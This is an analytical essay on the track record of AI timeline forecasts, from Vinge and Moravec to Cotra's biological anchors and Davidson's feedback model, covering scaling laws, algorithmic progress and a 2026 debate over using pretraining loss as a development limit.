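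Vinge's hardware claim came from a 1992 workshop at the company Thinking Machines, where most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might be so capable that computers were ten orders of magnitude short. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, the largest supercomputer matched it in 2005, within the majority's range. Vinge also expected many false starts in software, so that intelligent machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain, and this described the next thirty years better than Moravec's account did.

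Vernor Vinge also wrote that if the singularity was never going to happen, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Clock speeds did level off then, but heat was the cause, and AI progress later sped up anyway.

Vinge's window has four years left. AI systems already surpass most people in mathematics and programming, but the runaway he described, in which machines rapidly build their own successors beyond any human control, has not happened. The prediction is hard to score because he also allowed for several routes, including people working so closely with computers that the pair counts as superhuman, and a generous judge could say that this has already happened.

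Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI. His 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, puts the most likely year at about 2025, the expected value at 2028 and the 90 percent range at 2018 to 2036. According to Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), Legg started from the forecast that computers running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would be commonplace by 2020.

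The forecast was far too optimistic if speed is measured in 64-bit arithmetic. No machine on the TOP500 list ran that fast in 2020, and only a handful do now. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and many companies now own that many, so by that measure the forecast was a few years early.

At the end of 2011 Legg kept the same dates and added a nearer one. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine with human-like breadth.) DeepMind's Gato, which could caption pictures, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, appeared in May 2022, two and a half years late. It did not process sound and was mediocre at much of what it did.

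Legg still gives a date of 2028, but perhaps for something easier. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he now gives even odds that by 2028 there will be an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. His estimate has hardly changed if "human-level" meant minimal AGI in 2009, but it is now several years later if the term meant full AGI. Machines have also begun to achieve some of the exceptional feats before they can do all the ordinary tasks, whereas Legg's scale places those feats later.

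### Whose machine sets the pace?

Hanson asked whether the typical researcher's computer or the largest one determined the pace of progress. Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99 percent of AI laboratories to the remaining 1 percent would have made each of those researchers' computers a hundred times more powerful, an advantage of about seven years. Moravec expected that the political backlash would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that by Moravec's own logic this would still have been progress, and asked if he endorsed it. Hanson also argued that if extra researchers caused no inefficiency, the best plan would be to stop AI research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

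In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, in less than a week on two graphics cards made for games. Its main ingredients, convolutional networks and training by backpropagation, dated from the 1980s. This is close to what Moravec had described, an old idea that began to work once an ordinary researcher could afford enough computing. But AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, so faster hardware alone would not have been enough.

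After 2012, progress in machine intelligence depended more on the largest machines. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training GPT-4 eleven years later took about 10²⁵, or 20 million times as much. At the average pace for GPUs, computing per dollar rose only about 22-fold in that time. Bigger budgets, longer training runs and lower-precision arithmetic accounted for the remaining factor of nearly a million. Moravec had assumed that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person, though he told Hanson that "maybe Microsoft or someone else" would decide to give its researchers far more computing power. In 2020 Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI. But Moravec had expected the big money to come from selling robots.

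This spending explains how the dates could be roughly right even though the reasoning behind them was wrong. Moravec and Kurzweil didn't account for the computing needed for training when they estimated their dates, but they also underestimated how much companies would spend, and the two errors largely cancelled.

McCarthy's side of the argument has held up less well. A 1 MIPS computer would have taken about 300 billion years to train GPT-4, so the computers of the 1970s could not have produced AI this way, although they might have done so with a program nobody has found. But McCarthy was partly right, because researchers did need new ideas, including the transformer, the 2017 network design used in today's language models.

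Hanson's other objection was that faster computers would not supply missing knowledge. Language models overcame this by extracting the knowledge from text, which takes enormous amounts of computing. Hardware was a bottleneck even in those fields, but only after the internet had made the text available.

### AI predictions as a class

Four famous forecasters are a poor sample, but *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. The most common dates were 15 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Legg's 2009 forecast, 16 to 19 years ahead, also falls in this range, so an accurate date is weak evidence of a sound method.

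The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, and Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both categories. When people were sorted by occupation, 54 percent of the predictions by researchers working specifically on general intelligence were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers.

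The accidental comparison offers some evidence on whether hardware models predict better than unaided opinion, since predictions that rested on authority looked much like the rest. Grace doubts that this means much, because Kurzweil gives about the same date whether or not he mentions hardware. Armstrong and colleagues argue that models do better than judgement, but their evidence is general research on experts and the contrast between Kurzweil's predictions and his self-assessment. No study covered here has compared the accuracy of hardware-based dates with that of dates based on intuition.

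AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the data, leaving 65 predictions. Among those made before 2000, the median AI researcher expected human-level AI by 1988 and the median futurist by 2031. The futurists will almost certainly prove closer, and some of them, like Kurzweil, were extrapolating from hardware growth. But the two groups contain only seven and eight people, and the AI researchers mostly wrote earlier, when forecasts were generally more optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead.

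Armstrong and Sotala also objected to the whole category of forecasts they called "Moore's law hence AI". Such forecasts treat AI as a matter of steady work, which people predict fairly well, but it might require insights, which are harder to predict. The forecaster has to show that no insight is missing, and few tried. The paper's example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The objection was fair to the forecasters of the 1990s, who had no reason to think that computing power could lead to mathematical insight. It is weaker now that AI systems produce original proofs.

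### The forecasters nobody remembers

Armstrong and Sotala's examples of hardware-based predictors include Bostrom, who argued in 1998 for superintelligence by about 2033, and Dani Eder, who posted a forecast to an internet newsgroup in 1994. Few people now cite Eder. The mathematician I. J. Good is famous for the idea of an "intelligence explosion", but people seldom repeat his accompanying forecast, quoted by Vinge, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. People have also remembered Moravec's forecasts selectively. His forecast for the 2020s is well known, while his forecast of a supercomputer mind in about 2000 is remembered mainly because he recorded it himself.

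People who publicly predict a date also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts found that public statements put human-level AI roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did, probably because people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. The earlier dates may turn out to be more accurate, but that was not a reason to trust them at the time.

The method can produce dates decades apart, depending on the assumptions. Someone in 1998 could have started from 100 MIPS for $1,000, taken a brain estimate anywhere from Moravec's original 10¹² to Kurzweil's upper bound of 10¹⁹, and assumed a doubling time of one or two years. These assumptions give dates from 2011 to 2071. With enough forecasts spread across that range, a few were bound to fall in the 2020s.

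## Measured relations between compute and performance

Moravec and Kurzweil had to guess how much ability a given amount of computing would produce. Researchers have measured this in a few fields. To do so, they need a numerical score for ability and a way to change only the amount of computing. Chess programmers have had both for about half a century.

### Chess and other measured fields

In chess, a lead of 200 Elo rating points means an expected score of about 76 percent. Around 1980 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had his chess machine Belle play copies of itself that searched to different depths. Each extra ply (one move by one side) added about 200 points on average, but the gain shrank from more than 300 points at shallow depths to about 120 at the deepest. Searching one ply deeper means examining five or six times as many positions, so the average gain is about 80 points for each doubling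 of speed.

In a 1990 *Scientific American* article, the builders of Deep Thought, the strongest chess machine of the late 1980s, used a curve like this to forecast the strength of its successor. Deep Thought examined about 750,000 positions a second, and they planned for the successor to examine a billion. They wrote that if the relation between speed and strength held, the new machine would have a rating of about 3,400, which was 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov. This is a gain of 77 points per doubling of speed. They thought the machine might beat Kasparov as early as 1992.

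Its successor, Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997. At 200 million positions a second, the curve predicts a rating of about 3,200, high enough to score roughly five points out of six against him, but Deep Blue scored three and a half in the 1997 match. Six games are too few to measure a rating well, but the result suggests that the curve was about 250 points too high, equivalent to a roughly tenfold error in speed. The real error was probably larger, because the team had also improved Deep Blue's judgement of positions with help from grandmasters.

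The date was five years too early, partly because the hardware was late. It was still much closer than the forecast Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made in the late 1950s without such a curve. They expected a machine champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. Kurzweil extrapolated the ratings of the best machines year by year and, by his own later account, predicted a machine champion by 1998.

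Such a curve holds only for one type of program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating of about 2,900. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. An estimate of the computing needed for champion-level chess, based on Deep Blue in 1997, would have been far too high by 2009.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso extended this kind of measurement to Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power accounted for half or more of the improvement in all five fields, counting chess. They also found that a steady gain in results took exponential growth in computing. Roughly:

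P = a + b × log₁₀ C

P is performance, C is the computing used, and b is the gain in performance from each tenfold increase in computing. Since 1990, the computing used in these fields had grown by between 38 and 145 percent a year. Over a decade, those rates produce a 25-fold to nearly 8,000-fold increase, so the gains accumulate even when b is small.

The share credited to computing overstates the effect of faster machines alone, because it includes the changes in algorithms that people needed to use them. The two causes are also hard to separate because both grew over the same years.

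Because P rises with the logarithm of computing power, exponential growth in computing produces a steady improvement in P, which is easy to extrapolate. But a small error in the performance level needed produces a large error in the computing requirement, R. At 77 rating points per doubling of computing power, underestimating the champion's rating by 100 points makes R too small by a factor of 2.5.

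### Neural scaling laws

Language models have a comparable curve, but their score measures how well they predict text. A model assigns a probability p to each possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens that came next. If the model always gave the token that came next a probability of one in eight, its loss would be ln 8, or about 2.08. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 8 in this example.

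In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with OpenAI, and colleagues reported that loss falls as a power of training compute, provided the developers choose the size of the model well:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times (2²⁰) the compute. The trend held across many orders of magnitude, which made it look more like a law of physics than most results in AI do.

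Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the formula in 2022. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, they estimated:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term measures the part of the text that no model could predict. The other two measure how much worse the predictions get when the model is too small or has too little data. Training compute depends on the product of model size (N) and the amount of training text (D), so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann's group concluded that other developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used.

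They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used a similar amount of compute, with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the data. The formula gives losses of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60. The formula predicts the small difference in loss, but it can't be used to calculate the difference in exam scores.

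OpenAI made the best-known real forecast from such a curve. In 2023 it reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, excluding the hardest ones, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Larger models had been doing worse on another task, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

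### From predicting text to completing tasks

Success at a task does not follow loss smoothly, partly because a model gets a multiple-choice question right only when it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct text, so a model's loss can improve while it still gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

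Long tasks complicate forecasts further because one mistake can ruin the result. If a model has to get all 50 steps of a task right, it succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time when it is 90 percent reliable per step, and about 60 percent of the time when it is 99 percent reliable. A gradual improvement in each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability, and someone who had tested only the weaker models would have seen almost no successes to extrapolate from.

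Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores do follow a predictable curve. They returned to an earlier study of 46 tasks, which had proposed the relation:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

An equation relating task score to the model's error in predicting a chosen set of text closely fitted only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

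The 39 percent is the share of tasks on which a forecaster could have used a simple curve. Scale can also help on other tasks, such as those where performance jumps suddenly. The figure comes from one set of fairly small models, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

Their other results are harder to attribute to the choice of tasks. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on a collection of computer code. Small changes to a test also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

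Loss is a better guide to ability when developers keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 2025 result in which models trained on the same data had equal ability if they had equal loss, even when they differed in size, design and the way they divided text into tokens. But AI companies change their data from one model to the next, so the data seldom stays the same over the several years a forecast covers.

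### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 AI companies began to argue about whether loss could serve as a limit on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

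Pachocki also released OpenAI's own figures for loss, the logarithm of perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

OpenAI's list matches abilities with loss values, much as Moravec's list matched them with speeds in MIPS. It has the same weakness, because OpenAI matched the abilities to the numbers after seeing both. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 is a real prediction, but "transformative" is too vague to score easily.

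It is also hard to turn into a date. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take five or six months at the new pace and about three years at the old one.

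A forum commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the acceleration to OpenAI's recovery from a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The commenter argues that when OpenAI fixed the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived all at once. If so, the fast pace is partly a catch-up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the acceleration was an artefact of measurement, since OpenAI used a small sample of its own code and newer models train more heavily on code.

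The loss figures break from their trend, while two general indexes of AI capability do not. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing out a longer answer, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Loss was a poor guide to progress in the three years before the acceleration, whatever caused it. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement came after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt problems and reward it for good results, taught the newer models to reason at length before answering.

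Kaplan, whose 2020 paper made loss the standard measure, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing their training or the test format, and a limit would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

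The table gives some of the figures from Kaplan's reply, as reported by oaoage. The index combines results on many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four yet scores 12 points below o3. Its lead in loss is equal to more than a year's progress at OpenAI's old pace. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another problem with a limit on pretraining: companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

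Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit would slow progress. He took 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best such models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75) did not depend on lower loss. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web pages, which weakens Ord's objection.

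Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might well be smaller, because companies that could not lower their loss would work harder on everything else. They might also cheat, and Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

Kaplan argues convincingly against using loss alone. On these figures, even a perfect prediction of loss would leave about half of the recent gain in ability unexplained.

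### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and find the least compute needed to reach it each year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for the accuracy that AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have produced a smaller gain, roughly 11-fold, over the same seven years.

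Hernandez and Brown thought the figure might greatly understate progress because they could measure savings in compute only after a system had reached the target, and the largest savings may come before that. A method from 2005 might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match AlexNet, or might never have matched it. Someone forecasting an ability that no machine yet has needs the rate of progress before the target is reached, which they could not measure.

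Language models improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted an extended scaling law to models published from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Cotra's 2020 report assumed a much slower rate, which is one reason its forecast of effective compute was too low.

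With this method, algorithmic progress is a residual, the improvement that remains after accounting for compute. Epoch AI does something similar with its capability index, which covers many tests instead of loss alone. It combines the trend in scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. A residual includes everything the researchers did not account for, so better data and errors in the compute figures also count as algorithmic progress.

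Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used experiments to separate the effect of better data from other sources of progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had cut the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold.

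The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold in six years. This happens to match Hernandez and Brown's number, and it implies slower progress than the usual estimates for language models. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any data. Patel and Han also suspect that the main value of better recipes, which tests on small models cannot measure, was to make very large training runs possible, since earlier designs became unstable or ran out of memory.

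### Gains that appear only at large scale

Earlier estimates implied that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing the main innovations from small models one at a time and measuring the loss of efficiency. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature might explain up to another tenfold, for a total of less than 100-fold.

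Most of the missing gain came from innovations that help more as models grow. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for this effect of scale, they could account for a roughly 6,900-fold gain.

To see how this happens, suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.05) with an old method and as C^(−0.06) with a new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs an amount proportional to C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2. The saving is the ratio of the two amounts:

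saving ∝ C^1.2 / C = C^0.2

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 1.6. If the new method saves a factor of two at 10¹⁹ FLOP, it saves a factor of about 32 at 10²⁵. (These exponents are only for illustration.)

The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on who is training the model. By Gundlach's estimates, companies at the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while developers of small models gained about as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. This also makes good ideas harder to recognise early, because an innovation that will matter greatly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment.

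*Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached the opposite conclusion. When its model allowed the scaling exponents to improve over time, the estimated changes were so small that the study treated them as negligible. But the study relied on published models, and the newer ones were usually also larger, so it is hard to tell whether a gain came from the passage of time or from scale. Gundlach's group could vary the two separately, so their evidence is stronger on this point, although they had to extrapolate from small experiments to frontier models.

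### What this does to effective compute

Most recent forecasts use a single number for effective compute:

E = A × T

T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that Gundlach's results rule out this formula. To show what could replace it, the paper gives an extreme case:

E = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, in arbitrary units, the usual formula gives an E of 1,000 and the alternative gives 100. Under the alternative, doubling T quadruples E, but doubling A has no effect because there is too little compute to make use of the better algorithms. The truth presumably lies between the two formulas, but they give very different forecasts for a world in which AI systems rapidly improve algorithms while the supply of chips grows slowly.

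Scale dependence also affects forecasts in which compute growth slows. If training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, the C^0.2 saving in the earlier example adds another 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A forecaster who counts this gain as independent algorithmic progress will expect it to continue after training compute stops growing, but it would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on energy or chips could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially.

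*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out a more optimistic possibility. Researchers may have found improvements that suit large scale because compute was growing and they needed improvements of that kind. If compute stopped growing, they might look for savings at a fixed scale and find more of them than the past record suggests.

Among recent models, GPT-4.5 has more effective compute than o3 when measured by loss but less when measured by the capability index. No formula that gives each model a single number can produce both rankings, whatever the value of A, so a forecaster has to choose which kind of performance effective compute should represent. Part of the difference is that o3 uses more computing on each answer, much as a chess program does when it searches deeper, and a formula based on training compute leaves that out.

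Raw training compute has also become less informative. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That threshold is less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, and less than a thirtieth of what the fivefold yearly trend implies for the largest runs of 2026. Some of these models nevertheless advanced the frontier. Other companies may have trained models with as much compute as the trend implies.

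## The compute-based AI forecasts of 2018 to 2023 and their audits

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of how much computing the largest AI training runs had used. Training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero in late 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or increasing about 11.5-fold a year. Amodei and Hernandez cautioned that past growth could not show how long the trend would last.

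CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, reused the title early in 2022. Its *AI and Compute* said that the doubling had continued more or less without a break but was unlikely to go on much longer. It had already slowed. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and doubling every 3.4 months from there gives 8 × 10²⁵ for May 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that month, used about 3 × 10²³, so the trend was some 260 times too high. By the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, it was about 4,000 times too high.

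Extended to December 2026, the trend implies a training run of 8 × 10³² FLOP. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs have used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By one of Cotra's estimates, a dollar bought roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025. At that price, the 8 × 10³² FLOP run would cost about $200 trillion, nearly twice the world's annual economic output.

This is an error in forecasting hardware of more than five orders of magnitude in nine years, far larger than that of any supercomputer forecast. The trend began with a program trained on two graphics cards. A large company's research budget can cover a thousandfold increase in the cost of an experiment that starts at a few thousand dollars, but not of one that starts at $100 million.

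### Cotra's biological anchors

Two years later, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a much more careful attempt in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), and hers included an estimate of how much computing would be enough to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. In an interview about the draft, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that the model forecasts when somebody could afford the training, as a proxy for when the AI would arrive.

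She began with the training compute that the algorithms of 2020 would need. Three of her six estimates use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computing the model does for each second of thought at human speed. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, to allow for designs less efficient than evolution's. D is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. She expected the model to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on the ratio of computing to parameters in existing networks.

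H is the horizon, the time a model has to run before it gets feedback. Predicting the next word has a horizon of a second or less, while learning to run a research project might have a horizon of months or years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Lengthening it from seconds to years raises the median requirement from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

The other three estimates are based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. For the lifetime estimate, Cotra took the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs by the age of 32 and multiplied them by a thousand, because machines need far more data than people do. For the genome estimate, she assumed that the model would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and so would need less data. For the evolution estimate, she assumed a population of 10²¹ creatures with the nervous system of a roundworm,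 at 10⁴ FLOP/s each, over 10¹⁶ seconds.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | From about 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Below the medium horizon | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Two or three orders of magnitude below the long horizon | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Up to about 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
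| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra then ruled out any estimate below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10²⁷. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computing could produce transformative AI, some company would presumably have done it already.

Cotra assumed that spending on computing would jump to $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two and a half years, up to a cap of 1 percent of American GDP, with prices falling and algorithms improving at a similar pace. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the result as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, and she moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

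### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model did not account for AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson added this effect in his 2023 Open Philanthropy report. At each step, his simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of human cognitive tasks that AI can perform. It then adds the AI's labour to chip research, algorithm research and the wider economy, and carries the larger totals into the next step.

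Davidson's best guess is that AI could automate 20 percent of tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶. If AI does a share x of the work, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Plentiful AI labour raises this multiplier further, to as much as 1/(1 − x)³ under his guess about bottlenecks. Automating 20 percent of tasks would therefore speed work up by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half would speed it up by a factor of 2 to 8.

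One odd consequence is that widening the gap between partly useful AI and full automation makes full automation arrive sooner. The endpoint stays at 10³⁶, so with a wider gap AI starts helping with research earlier.

Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's framework. In his best-guess comparison, help from early AI systems accounted for about six years of the difference and faster growth in spending for about two. He also estimated that running a model for longer, instead of training a bigger one, would bring the date forward by another five years. This is probably why others quote his model as giving 2040.

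He kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, a doubling every two and a half years. He called this conservative because most measurements showed a doubling every one or two years. Elsewhere in the same report, he wrote that AI software was already doubling about once a year. He expected a faster rate to make the date two to five years earlier.

### Assumed and observed growth

Two audits have compared these assumptions with what happened, and they disagree about what the assumptions were. Crox's *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025) puts the growth of effective compute in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year, against 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. Alexander wrote in the February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth and that actual growth was 10.7-fold.

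Both forecasters expected growth to slow after a few years. Cotra assumed that spending would jump to $1 billion by 2025, a rise of about fourfold a year, so effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year until then and about 2.3-fold a year afterward. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* combines her assumptions into a gain of about 10¹³ over 30 years, an average of 2.7-fold a year. Davidson expected growth of about fivefold a year while companies devoted more of the world's chips to their largest training runs, and about 2.5-fold a year after that.

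The lower figure is therefore the better summary, and Cotra's date confirms it. Davidson's inputs imply that Cotra's median requirement was about 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2019. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would close that gap in 30 years, in about 2050, while 3.6-fold growth would take 22 years. Alexander may have taken the 3.6-fold figure from the wrong column, since he also gives it as the observed growth of physical compute.

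This changes the earlier example of the waiting-time formula, which assumed a rate of 3.6. At a rate of 2.5, a thirty-year wait shrinks to about twelve years instead of sixteen.

The table breaks the growth into its factors. All the numbers are yearly multiples.

| Factor | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson, later years | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
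| Computing per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3, then faster | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Longer training runs | Left out | Left out | Left out | Up to 1.3 |
| Physical compute | 5 | 1.7 | 1.6, then faster | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 10.7 to 12 |

Cotra's 2020 forecast of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025 was close. The inputs that Hadshar compared with the superforecasters' answers were $1 billion of spending and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which multiply to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, one of the largest runs that year, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. The largest runs seem to have cost nearer half a billion dollars, so Cotra apparently overestimated spending and underestimated FLOP per dollar, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

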